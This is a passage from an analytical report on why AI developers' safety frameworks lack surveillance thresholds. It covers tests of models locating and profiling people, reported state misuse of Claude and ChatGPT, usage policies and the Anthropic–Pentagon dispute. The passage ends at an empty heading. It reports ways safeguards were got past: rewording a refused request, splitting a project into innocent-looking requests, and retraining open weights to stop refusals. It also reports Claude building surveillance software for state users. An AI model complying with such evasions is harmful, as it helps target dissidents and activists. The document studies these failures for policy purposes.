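Anthropic says it did not measure uplift directly. Its photo test has no human results on the same images, and the only human baseline in its account-linking test is an estimate of reading time. The comparison with private investigators is better, but those investigators were already skilled and already had AI, so the comparison doesn't show how much a model helps a jealous former partner who would otherwise use a search engine and a $30 people-finding website. A developer could measure this by asking novices to find information about the same volunteers, giving half of them the model and the other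 half only the older tools. Companies already run similar trials for biology, and a surveillance trial wouldn't need a laboratory.

Linking test scores to harm is much harder. About a quarter of the volunteers who read their dossiers thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them. This is useful evidence of what they feared, but the actual harm depends on who gets the dossier. Evidence of real misuse can help. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes how a Chinese religious affairs office replaced many teams of analysts with one office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Establishing harm would also require knowing what happened to the people it investigated.

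Harm may not rise steadily with a model's ability. Almost all the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossier. The agent mistook a family cat with a Facebook page for a volunteer's sister, and it wrongly accused someone else of exaggerating professional achievements. Unlike a flawed recipe for a pathogen, which will usually fail, an inaccurate list of dissidents can still get people arrested. A police force that doesn't care about mistakes might do more damage with a mediocre model than a careful force would do with an excellent one, and a threshold based only on accuracy would miss this.

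Finally, someone has to choose the cut-off, and the right choice depends on the threat. Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have almost identical median errors on photos, but Kimi K3 gets within 1 km about 1.7 times as often. The two models are equally useful to a ministry deciding which regional police force to contact, but Kimi K3 is clearly more useful to a stalker looking for a house. A developer could set a separate cut-off for each threat model, but no standard exists for any of them.

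An obvious threshold would be matching a professional investigator at a small fraction of the cost. The evidence from the seven volunteers suggests that existing agents have already done this. A developer that adopted this threshold today would probably have to add safeguards to models it already sells. Developers might not welcome the threshold for that reason, but the ability can still be measured.

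Holding back one company's model may achieve little if everyone can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good. This is a reasonable worry on the tweet test, where the best median location error was 20.1 km and GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, managed 31.0 km. But the gap on photos is about tenfold, and open-weight models also did worse at linking accounts when people were careful. The tests can therefore distinguish between models, at least on the harder tasks.

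### Comparison with biology and cyberattack

These gaps are not a good reason to exclude surveillance from frameworks, because some tests for the risks already included have them too. No company will let a volunteer build a biological weapon to see if a model helps, so companies use less direct tests. To assess Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used, among other things, the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. A model that answers well might help a terrorist, but the test covers few of the many steps between a correct answer and an outbreak.

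The cut-offs in biology also involve a lot of judgement. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post about a later system card, notes that Mythos 5.1 fell short of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, meaning that Anthropic believes the model can't replace a rare specialist. Presumably the company reached this view after many tests, but no single score would be enough to establish it.

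Surveillance tests can match the real activity more closely than biology tests in one respect, which is that testers can observe the whole task. Finding out where a consenting volunteer lives involves the same work as finding out where a victim lives, whereas biology testers can observe only parts of the process. The path from success to harm is much clearer in biology, however, because a working pandemic pathogen is dangerous whoever has it, while the danger of a correct address usually depends on who has it.

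Cyberattack tests are probably the best of the three. Anthropic assessed the hacking ability of Mythos 5.1 with suites that include OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147, which involve real software. Testers can see whether an attack works, and a working attack on a widely used browser is plainly dangerous, but the damage depends on how quickly people install updates and what the attacker wants. A developer that accepts this uncertainty for hacking could accept somewhat more for surveillance, though it could fairly want more evidence first.

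Uncertainty about biological risk has also been enough to prompt action, as when several companies added safeguards in 2025. Those companies' frameworks would not require any action after an inconclusive test of surveillance capability.

### How much the difficulty explains

The difficulty of measuring surveillance capability explains fairly well why the early frameworks had no numerical threshold for it. Until 2026, the published tests mostly covered guessing personal details, and a developer could reasonably have doubted that a good score meant much. This explanation is less convincing now, because Lermen and colleagues published their results in February 2026, two months before Google DeepMind last revised its framework and five months before Anthropic did.

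Difficulty of measurement doesn't by itself explain why surveillance has no entry of any kind. Google DeepMind's framework includes manipulation even though research on it is immature, and immature tests would be a reason to make surveillance one of OpenAI's Research Categories. OpenAI could still exclude surveillance on grounds of severity.

The explanation is weakest for Anthropic, which has now built the tests. Anthropic writes that progress in these areas could change how developers should train, protect and release their models, and that tests that give early warning of further military and intelligence uses will be "a crucial area of work". That is more or less the purpose of a frontier safety framework. But these statements appear in a research post, which doesn't oblige the company to run the tests on its next model or to do anything if the scores rise.

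Paleka and colleagues want developers to assess models' ability to conduct intrusive investigations before release, as they do for hacking, according to ifanr. Even without an agreed cut-off, a developer could start by publishing each new model's scores and explaining what increase would lead it to add safeguards.

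## Surveillance misuse found on deployed models

State-linked users already use commercial AI models for surveillance. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's threat report for September, describes operations that Anthropic cut off from Claude between January and July. Most of the users worked for a government or sold to one. They had Claude write surveillance software, sort people by their politics and compile files on dissidents. None of them used Anthropic's strongest models.

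### One consultant in Mali

The largest system was Lakana 360, a platform that monitors all three of Mali's mobile networks. A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to do most of the engineering. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards, roughly one for every resident. It collects call records, texts and voice calls, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, and checks them against the national biometric registry.

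Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, but the consultant removed the warrant requirement from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number.

Claude wrote software for the platform but did not read the intercepted messages, because models running on local machines produce the dossiers. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the consultant's work with Claude, but it could not switch off the platform.

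Claude mostly did the work of programmers here, whereas the ministry in the earlier example was short of people to read files. The state still had to supply access to the phone networks, which no model can provide.

### Chinese police and security offices

In the four operations that Anthropic links to surveillance by or for the Chinese state, Claude mostly did analysts' work. The religious affairs office that reportedly produced thousands of investigations a month used Claude to compile files on Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups and Falun Gong. The template for each file included anything that could serve as leverage over the person. Anthropic's detailed account describes one operator running four lines of work but doesn't explain how the company knows that the office once needed many teams, so the claim about how much labour was saved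 is weaker evidence than the files themselves.

Another set of accounts belonged to people connected with city police and state security. One of them asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest, and Claude refused. After the user reworded the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for close monitoring, coercive questioning or interception before they could file petitions. A state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on activists abroad, asked it for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and wrote a manual to show colleagues how to do the same.

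A third user, who spoke no Arabic, tried to recruit informants in Syria with access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Claude turned messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups into profiles that noted who had money troubles or relatives still in Xinjiang. It drafted recruitment messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies, but declined requests for covert interrogation and for fake personas on a large scale. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

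The remaining operation was more routine. A contractor's automated system rated foreign news articles for political sensitivity and turned them into briefings for officials, handling 15 to 30 or more articles a day. One person could read that many in a morning. Claude saved the contractor some clerical work, and Anthropic accepts that the operation involved no novel capabilities.

### Iranian units and a commercial vendor

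Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it associates with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, or roughly 25 per working day. It has seven departments and provincial offices, so it could probably have done this without AI. Its use of Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and name 39 opposition and diaspora accounts is better evidence of what AI adds, because one person spending ten seconds on each tweet would have needed about eleven weeks just to read them.

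The other unit had Claude help build a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but collected the identities of social media users. Both units sent data to a central case-management system whose files record a person's beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but complied with many requests for the underlying software.

Private companies also build surveillance tools. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it ties to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. Its user was building a platform to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf into groups such as "clerical", "military" and "youth", and to estimate their location and politics. The journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a similar S2T product in 2023, from a leaked brochure, so such products were being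 marketed before Claude could have helped build them. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no sign that the vendor had used the later stages against real targets.

Some surveillance appears under other headings in the same report. A propaganda network linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. A user whom Anthropic connects to United Arab Emirates officials compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists. These cases suggest that AI surveillance is not limited to China and Iran, or to governments.

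### ChatGPT and surveillance on other models

OpenAI's cases are mostly smaller, and users often had ChatGPT do supporting work for surveillance that was meant to run on other systems. In OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), users who were probably in China had ChatGPT debug code and write sales pitches for a tool meant to find calls for protests about human rights in China and report them to the Chinese authorities. The code usually referred to Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta small enough to run on a good laptop. OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had deployed the tool.

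OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes users at a similarly early stage. One wanted promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs. ChatGPT helped write about these systems but did not run them, and OpenAI could not confirm that any government used either system. Other users asked who was funding a critical account on X and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them public information that did not include the names or funding sources they wanted.

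OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the organisation behind such requests in much more detail. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to the status reports, 300 people worked on these operations in one province, and teams there had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. The status reports also described a website that published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet.

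The same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send alerts about them. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing data but gave no ideas for collecting it. That is a fairly good result for the safeguards, although storing data is also part of running a surveillance system.

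Anthropic and OpenAI both found users targeting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li, whose X account shares protest footage and censored news. Anthropic found one of the Chinese operations monitoring the account, and both of OpenAI's 2026 reports describe users trying to harass him. Because the companies have separate investigators, this overlap is better evidence of real demand than either company's interpretation of its own logs.

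### Google and Microsoft

Google has reported a case in which profiling led towards hacking. According to The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding*, a known Chinese group used Gemini to compile information on particular people in Pakistan and on separatist organisations in several countries. Google disabled the group's assets, but acknowledged that the group's campaign had included similar targets in Pakistan. A framework that covers cyberattacks might address the hacking in such an operation, but the profiling happens earlier.

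Microsoft's best-known case concerned cloud services more than the abilities of a model. In September 2025 the company cut off storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, as Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) reports. An internal review had found preliminary evidence supporting press reports of a surveillance system in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened that review because the Guardian and two other outlets had uncovered the case first. According to the Guardian's account, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appeared to have moved its data elsewhere within days of the first story.

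### Which users get caught

These cases show that there is demand for surveillance misuse and that many of the users are linked to states. State users may be unusually easy to spot, though, so the cases can't show that states account for most of the misuse. One Chinese contractor told Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese government, and a user in the religious affairs case disclosed that they were a state information security officer. A man looking for his former wife would more likely say he was trying to find an old friend, and if he asked only once, an investigator would have little to notice.

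Anthropic rarely explains how it found a surveillance operation, so outsiders can't tell which kinds its methods would miss. It also chose to report its most notable and novel cases, and cautions that they are not typical misuse. OpenAI calls its 2025 cases a "limited snapshot". OpenAI also presents its work against authoritarian regimes as part of promoting "democratic AI", which may lead it to look hardest at China. A police force that lawfully uses a model under a contract would probably not appear in either company's reports, even if it watched many people.

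The reports also do not show how common the misuse is. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts it banned for hacking over the year to March 2026, but it gives no comparable total for surveillance. Even with a total, the main uncertainty would be how many accounts went undetected. Fifty banned accounts could be half of the accounts involved if there were 100, or 1% if there were 5,000.

Open-weight models make Anthropic's count of surveillance operations even less informative. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some users had switched to open-source models once the company's safeguards and bans made Claude too inconvenient. If better enforcement drives more users away, Anthropic will find fewer surveillance operations while the amount of surveillance stays the same or grows.

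There is even less evidence of harm. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Mali's security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition figures. This shows how dangerous the client is, but Anthropic does not trace any particular arrest to Lakana 360. The user in OpenAI's February 2026 case wrote that critics had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely. OpenAI takes these claims seriously but couldn't verify them all, and people who write status reports for their superiors have a reason to exaggerate. Several accounts the operation had attacked were still active at the end of November 2025.

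### Thresholds set at the frontier

A framework built around the newest models might not have covered any of Anthropic's surveillance cases. The users had Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not the Fable or Mythos classes, and much of their work was ordinary office work such as translating posts, summarising articles, filling in templates and fixing code. If Llama 3.1 8B could really run the protest-monitoring tool, some of this work requires far less capability than any current commercial model has. A developer that looks only for abilities its previous models lacked would find little in these tasks to trigger new safeguards.

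Tests of how well Claude links accounts or locates photos would have revealed little about the danger in Mali, because the consultant needed help with programming. A threshold low enough to catch that kind of help would also cover much legitimate software work.

The absence of Fable and Mythos is weaker evidence than it first appears, however, because Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model of that class for general use, only on 9 June 2026. For most of the period, Opus was the strongest class available to ordinary customers. Opus isn't obviously weak at surveillance, since Opus 5 came within two kilometres of the Mythos models' median error when locating people from their tweets. Anthropic doesn't break down the cases by model version, so some of the users may have had the best model available to them. Better safeguards on the newer classes might also have deterred people, although the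 ones Anthropic mentions in this report are aimed at hacking.

There is also a good argument that stronger models would make the problem worse. One consultant did work in Mali that would once have taken an engineering team, but presumably still had to know enough to direct the project and connect it to three phone networks. With a more capable model, an official with no technical background might manage it. The Syrian case supports this, because the user needed neither Arabic nor specialist staff. Surveillance could also expand if models become reliable enough to follow a whole population for months with little checking. Klein told Axios that AI has so far made state spying cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Their choice of targets could change once watching one more person costs almost nothing.

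A frontier threshold could still help catch the next expansion in surveillance, even if it came too late for existing uses. To cover both, a developer could define the threshold by the work involved, for example whether one person with the model can run a monitoring operation that used to need a team. It would then have to test every model it sells, including older ones, and retest them when it adds new tools. One Chinese police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to collect posts, query a government database and send out daily reports. Testing the model at launch without tools could easily have underestimated its usefulness for this work.

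Many existing models might cross such a threshold, and their developers would then need effective safeguards. Refusals alone probably wouldn't be enough. In another Iranian case, Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests, but did less well when the user split the project into small, innocent-looking requests. To recognise such a project, a developer has to look across sessions and accounts and consider who the customer is, as Anthropic's investigators already do when they enforce the usage policy.

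## Usage policies and the dual-use argument

Developers put their rules about surveillance in their usage policies. Anthropic says in its scaling policy that it leaves concerns other than catastrophic risk to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. One possible reason is dual use. The same ability can help a stalker find a house or a rescue team find a lost hiker. A rule about use can forbid the first and allow the second, which a test of the model can't do. No developer has given this as its reason for leaving surveillance out of a framework, but it fits the way their policies work.

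### What the policies ban

The policies vary a lot in age and detail. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in effect since 12 November 2026, has a section on surveillance, censorship and law enforcement. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is nearly two years old and deals with the subject in a few words. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to Grok, the chatbot of the company formerly called xAI. Microsoft has replaced its older *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* with a single code for all its AI services.

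| Company | Banned uses | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tracking people's location, movements, communications, online activity or associations without consent; building surveillance tools; unmasking, locating or compiling files on people in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them; predictive policing; finding content for a government to censor | Tracking that people have agreed to; aggregated or anonymised analysis; content moderation; authorised security research; legal research by police and courts; journalism |
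| OpenAI | Aggregating, monitoring, profiling or distributing private or sensitive information without authorisation; live biometric identification in public; classifying people by their behaviour or traits | Police, intelligence and national security work needs OpenAI's approval; case-by-case exceptions for particular partners |
| Google | Tracking or monitoring people without consent; using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work; cases where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm |
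| SpaceXSI | Violating a person's privacy; espionage; stalking; doxing (publishing someone's private details) | None specific to these uses |
| Microsoft (older code) | Ongoing surveillance; inferring race, gender or exact age from images | Surveillance allowed with the person's valid consent |

Anthropic's rules cover nearly all the misuse it found on its own models. The ban on building surveillance tools applies to the consultant in Mali, who used Claude to write code, and the ban on tracking extends to analyzing data that was already collected. These limits aren't new. Anthropic reworded its rules for law enforcement in 2025, and its *Usage policy update* said the rewording did not change what was allowed.

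Several of OpenAI's bans closely follow those in the EU AI Act, including those on facial recognition databases and on predicting crime from someone's traits alone. OpenAI's general privacy rule covers "private or sensitive information", so a customer who has ChatGPT collect a stranger's public posts could argue that the rule doesn't apply. The separate ban on profiling would probably cover a customer who then inferred the stranger's politics. It's less clear whether either rule covers someone who only asks where a holiday photo was taken.

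Google's wording is broad enough to cover most surveillance, but its exception for public benefit is equally broad. Almost any interior ministry would claim that its surveillance benefits the public, and Google would have to decide whether to accept that claim. SpaceXSI's rules have no clause specifically on surveillance. They clearly prohibit stalking, but a police force that uses Grok to read a city's public posts breaks them only if this counts as espionage or a violation of privacy.

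Microsoft used to set unusually strict limits on police use of its AI. According to Quartz, it barred American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI Service for facial recognition, and barred police anywhere from using it to identify people in real time with body-worn or dashboard cameras. Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* replaced those rules with differently worded ones, designed partly to fit newer regulations such as the AI Act.

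Anthropic's and OpenAI's default rules for police differ considerably. Anthropic bans customers from using Claude to monitor people in law enforcement investigations or to suggest whom to investigate, and makes no exception for an officer with a warrant. OpenAI allows police work that it has reviewed and approved. Both companies can agree to different terms with government customers.

Anthropic's policy is less restrictive for employers. An employer may have Claude evaluate a worker's performance if a qualified person reviews the result and the worker knows that AI was involved. Monitoring the worker's social media accounts would require the worker's consent.

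### How developers enforce the rules

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives a detailed account of how the company enforces its usage policy. Suppose a customer uploads 500 anonymous posts and asks Claude who wrote them, so that the police can visit the authors. Anthropic has several chances to intervene:

1. Claude may refuse, because Anthropic trains it to decline some harmful requests.
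2. Classifiers check the conversation as it happens. These are Claude models that Anthropic has prompted or trained to recognise particular violations, and several can run at once.
3. If a classifier flags the request, Anthropic can automatically add instructions that steer Claude's answer. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop Claude from answering at all.
4. Anthropic also looks for patterns across many conversations. One method condenses each interaction into a summary and then analyses an account's summaries together.
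5. Investigators examine the most serious cases and try to work out who is behind them. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, their leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources.
6. Anthropic warns the customer or restricts or bans the account. It uses what it has learned to improve its classifiers and policies, and sometimes shares the findings with governments and other companies.

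Searching for patterns is probably the most useful step against surveillance, but Anthropic described the summary method as a way to monitor computer use and hacking, and did not mention surveillance. One drawback of the method is that a company using it to prevent surveillance has to monitor its own customers, including any journalists and activists among them.

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Investigators can't have looked closely at more than a tiny fraction of these. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so it doesn't measure how much surveillance the company stops.

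Google also combines automated systems with human review. According to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies users when it confirms a violation and may restrict repeat violators, who can appeal. This is reasonable for someone who has misunderstood the rules, but it would do little to stop a stalker who needs only one address.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced new classifiers alongside its tests of how well models can find people and design weapons. In its summary of the research, Anthropic presents the classifiers as a way to block misuse for both surveillance and conventional weapons, but when it describes them in more detail, it mentions only requests related to weapons development. In its threat report from the same month, Anthropic likewise describes new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons. The company may have a classifier that blocks surveillance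 requests in real time, but the only public evidence for one is a phrase in the research summary.

Anthropic responded to the surveillance cases mostly by banning accounts and building detections based on how each operation worked. A detection that recognises one contractor's report templates should help catch that contractor if they come back, but it is less likely to catch a police force in another country that has never used Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards performed unevenly, and that in one case Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention. It says it is using these findings to develop new safeguards and train its models.

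Stricter blocking would also affect innocent customers. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports that users describe a surge in harmless requests blocked by a usage-policy classifier. The problem could easily be worse for surveillance, because so many people look each other up for ordinary reasons. Suppose customers make 100,000 requests a day to identify or locate someone, and 500 of these are malicious. A classifier that catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the others would block 450 malicious requests and 1,990 innocent ones, so more than four-fifths of the blocked requests would be harmless.

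### The dual-use argument

If four people upload the same photo of a hillside cottage and ask a model where it is, the correct answer is the same for all of them. They could be a journalist checking whether a politician secretly owns the cottage, an insurance investigator who suspects a false claim, a mountain rescuer looking for a missing hiker who sent the photo that morning, and a man whose former wife has moved away to escape him.

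A test before release would measure how often the model gets the answer right, but the developer couldn't learn from the score which of the four would be asking. If the developer responded to a high score by making the model worse at the task, the model would become less useful to the rescuer as well as the stalker. Linking records also has both legitimate and harmful uses. A bank does it to find a fraud ring, and a detective with a court order does it to find a kidnapper.

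Usage rules can take purpose, consent and legal authority into account. For example, Anthropic's ban on unmasking and locating people applies when the customer means to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm the target. OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* comes close to stating the general argument, although it concerns military operations. It rejects a fixed line between offensive and defensive uses because the same capability can count as either, depending on its "purpose, context, and intended effects". On domestic surveillance, it objects to monitoring that is "unauthorized or unconstrained", which makes legal authority part of the test.

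The dual-use argument is a good argument for usage rules but a less convincing one against testing. A developer can write a rule about purpose and still not know a customer's purpose, because it sees only a photo and a question, and a stalker can easily claim to be a rescuer.

The existing rules also don't sort users as neatly as the argument implies. Read literally, Anthropic's ban on tracking someone's location without consent could prohibit tracking the hiker, and rescue isn't among the listed exceptions. The exception for fraud detection covers people who have agreed to checks, such as a bank's customers, but not a claimant whose posts an insurer reads in secret. Anthropic surely wouldn't ban a mountain rescue team, but that decision would depend more on its staff's judgement than on the rule's wording.

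### Biology and hacking are dual use too

Dual use hasn't stopped developers from addressing other risks. The knowledge that helps someone make a virus more dangerous can also help a vaccine researcher, and people have to find a flaw in a browser before they can fix or exploit it. OpenAI and Anthropic still test for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and then decide who should have full use of them.

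For hacking, this means vetted access. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes the Cyber Verification Program, which gives qualifying security professionals more advanced capabilities and blocks less of their work. Everyone else can use Claude to review code, patch known flaws and look for vulnerabilities in their own software, but classifiers may interrupt work such as malware analysis. Anthropic has a similar programme for the life sciences. OpenAI gives selected American and allied partners in public health and biodefence access to its GPT-Rosalind model, according to the company's *Government national security partnerships*.

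Dual use is therefore a weak reason to skip testing, though it is a reason to choose safeguards carefully afterwards. Anthropic reasons similarly about its weapons classifiers. It expects them to be imperfect because the underlying engineering is dual use, but thinks it better to start with imperfect classifiers and improve them than to leave the risk alone. The same reasoning seems to apply to surveillance.

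Vetted access would be harder to arrange for surveillance than for biology or cybersecurity. Virologists and security researchers are fairly small groups, and most have an employer or a professional record that a company can check. People with a good reason to look someone up include landlords, adoptees, reporters and people meeting a date for the first time, and most of them have no credentials to show. Police forces, ministries and data brokers could prove who they are most easily, but they could also do the most damage.

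Consent is also a less useful test for surveillance than for hacking. In its rules on hacking, Anthropic can allow people to attack systems they own or have permission to test, which separates most legitimate security work from crime. The equivalent for surveillance would be permission from the person being investigated. A bank can get this from its customers, but a reporter investigating a corrupt minister can't.

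A developer could avoid part of this problem by limiting how many people a customer can identify, instead of restricting individual searches. It often can't tell why a customer wants to identify someone, but it can count how many people the customer is trying to identify. It could let anyone look up a few people and require approval for bulk identification. Hardly anyone needs to unmask 10,000 pseudonymous accounts, and those who do, such as a social network looking for fake accounts, are usually organisations that the developer can vet. A customer could split the searches across many customer accounts, so the developer would also need to monitor for links between them. This wouldn't stop the man looking for his former wife, but it would address mass surveillance, which fits a safety framework best.

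### What a framework would add

OpenAI has criticised other AI companies for relying mainly on usage policies as safeguards in national security work, in a statement reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*. But for ordinary customers, OpenAI's own rules on surveillance are also in a usage policy. A developer that added surveillance to its framework would keep its usage policy rules on surveillance and take on some further duties.

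The most important step would be to test models for surveillance abilities before release. Anthropic already runs tests based on its usage policy, on topics such as child exploitation and self-harm, but these measure whether Claude follows the rules. It reserves capability tests, which measure what a model would enable someone to do, for high-risk domains such as hacking and biological weapons.

A company can test for smaller harms without a framework. Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. It developed new ways to detect this and gave itself the option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. If spam can justify this much work before a launch, surveillance should too. A framework would commit the company to doing the work for every model covered, instead of letting it decide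 each time.

Anthropic's usage rules on surveillance currently stay the same however good Claude becomes at it. A framework with a published threshold would also let outsiders hold the company to it, by asking whether a new model had crossed the threshold and what the company had done in response.

The required safeguards would then get stronger as the model improved. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that users can't reliably get around their safeguards. For novel weapons, it recommends safeguards good enough to defeat even well-funded groups. The Chinese user reworded a refused request and got guidance that named ten citizens to target. This broke the usage policy, and the user lost the account. If a framework set a similar standard for surveillance, the case would also count as evidence that Anthropic's safeguards weren't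 good enough.

Frameworks also cover theft of a model's weights, the parameters that make it work. A foreign intelligence service that stole them could run the model on its own computers and ignore the usage policy. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends security at roughly SL4 on a scale from the research institute RAND, a level meant to withstand most attacks by the best state hackers. A surveillance threshold might add little protection for the strongest models, because Anthropic already secures their weights against theft due to the risk of biological weapons, and the same security keeps out a thief who wants the model for surveillance. It would matter more for a model that was good at finding people but not especially dangerous in biology.

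A usage policy written for customers also doesn't cover the company's own staff. If AI reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends an internal usage policy that even the chief executive can't bypass. A similar rule for surveillance might stop a senior employee from using an unreleased model to find out who had been talking to journalists.

Finally, a framework can bring in outside reviewers. Anthropic plans to have at least one independent expert review its Risk Reports once its models reach the automated research threshold. If surveillance were a listed risk, the reviewer could question the company's tests and its reasons for thinking its safeguards are adequate. Someone who reads only the usage policy can see the rules but can't tell how well they work.

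A framework that covered surveillance wouldn't help anyone tell a rescuer from a stalker, so developers would still need rules about purpose. It also might not lead to much action. Anthropic's current scaling policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Neither a framework nor a usage policy gives people under surveillance a right to have their files corrected or deleted.

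### Open-weight models

Usage policies have little force once anyone can download a model. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1, for example, forbade people to collect or infer sensitive personal information without legally required consent. Yet OpenAI found a Chinese protest-monitoring tool whose code referred to a Llama 3.1 model, and Meta had no account to ban. Users who run a model themselves can also leave out any classifiers and retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests.

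One advantage of a framework for open-weight models is that it requires developers to test a model before deciding whether to publish its weights. But the companies behind Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, the Chinese open-weight models that Anthropic tested, weren't among the twelve with published frameworks in December 2025.

Once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall the copies. Anthropic calls for urgent research into making open-weight models safer, and suggests that governments look for ways to make society more resilient to them. It also plans to keep testing these models as a "reality check" on how much safeguards on proprietary models can achieve alone.

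## Government customers and political sensitivity

Governments are the most likely users of mass surveillance, and they also buy AI models and regulate the companies that make them. A developer might therefore leave surveillance out of its framework to avoid offending them. This is an inference by outsiders, and no developer has given it as a reason. The published criticism is about contracts rather than safety frameworks, so extending it to frameworks needs separate evidence. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's muddled account of its Pentagon contract raised questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding. Intelligibberish's blog post *Google Hands the Pentagon Its Entire AI Stack for Classified Work* (2026) suggests that Google signed its own contract after seeing how the government had treated Anthropic.

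The best evidence comes from a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon demanded

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, and by January 2026 these allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But the terms always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

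For a long time the bans caused no trouble. While they were in force, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The bans were purely contractual. The government version of Claude recorded risk scores for the Pentagon's prompts, but Anthropic couldn't see the prompts or the scores, and the monitoring tool couldn't block anything.

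In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two bans.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. He wrote that where it is legal, this is only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. His example was that the government can buy, without a warrant, data such as records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI can combine it into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so his limit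 would protect Americans but not people abroad.

Anthropic also had a more technical reason, which was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In an email to the Pentagon, Amodei said the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Developers usually discuss risks this way in their safety frameworks, but Amodei's public statement doesn't mention Anthropic's scaling policy.

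Anthropic feared that the Pentagon would use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in doing so and called such surveillance illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. So the two sides disagreed mainly about who should set the limit and what the law already covers. A ban adds little to a contract that allows only lawful uses if mass surveillance is always illegal, but it adds a great deal if the Pentagon can lawfully buy and analyse a million people's location histories. Tech Policy Press suggests that the treatment of such data was central to the dispute.

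### The government's measures and the court rulings

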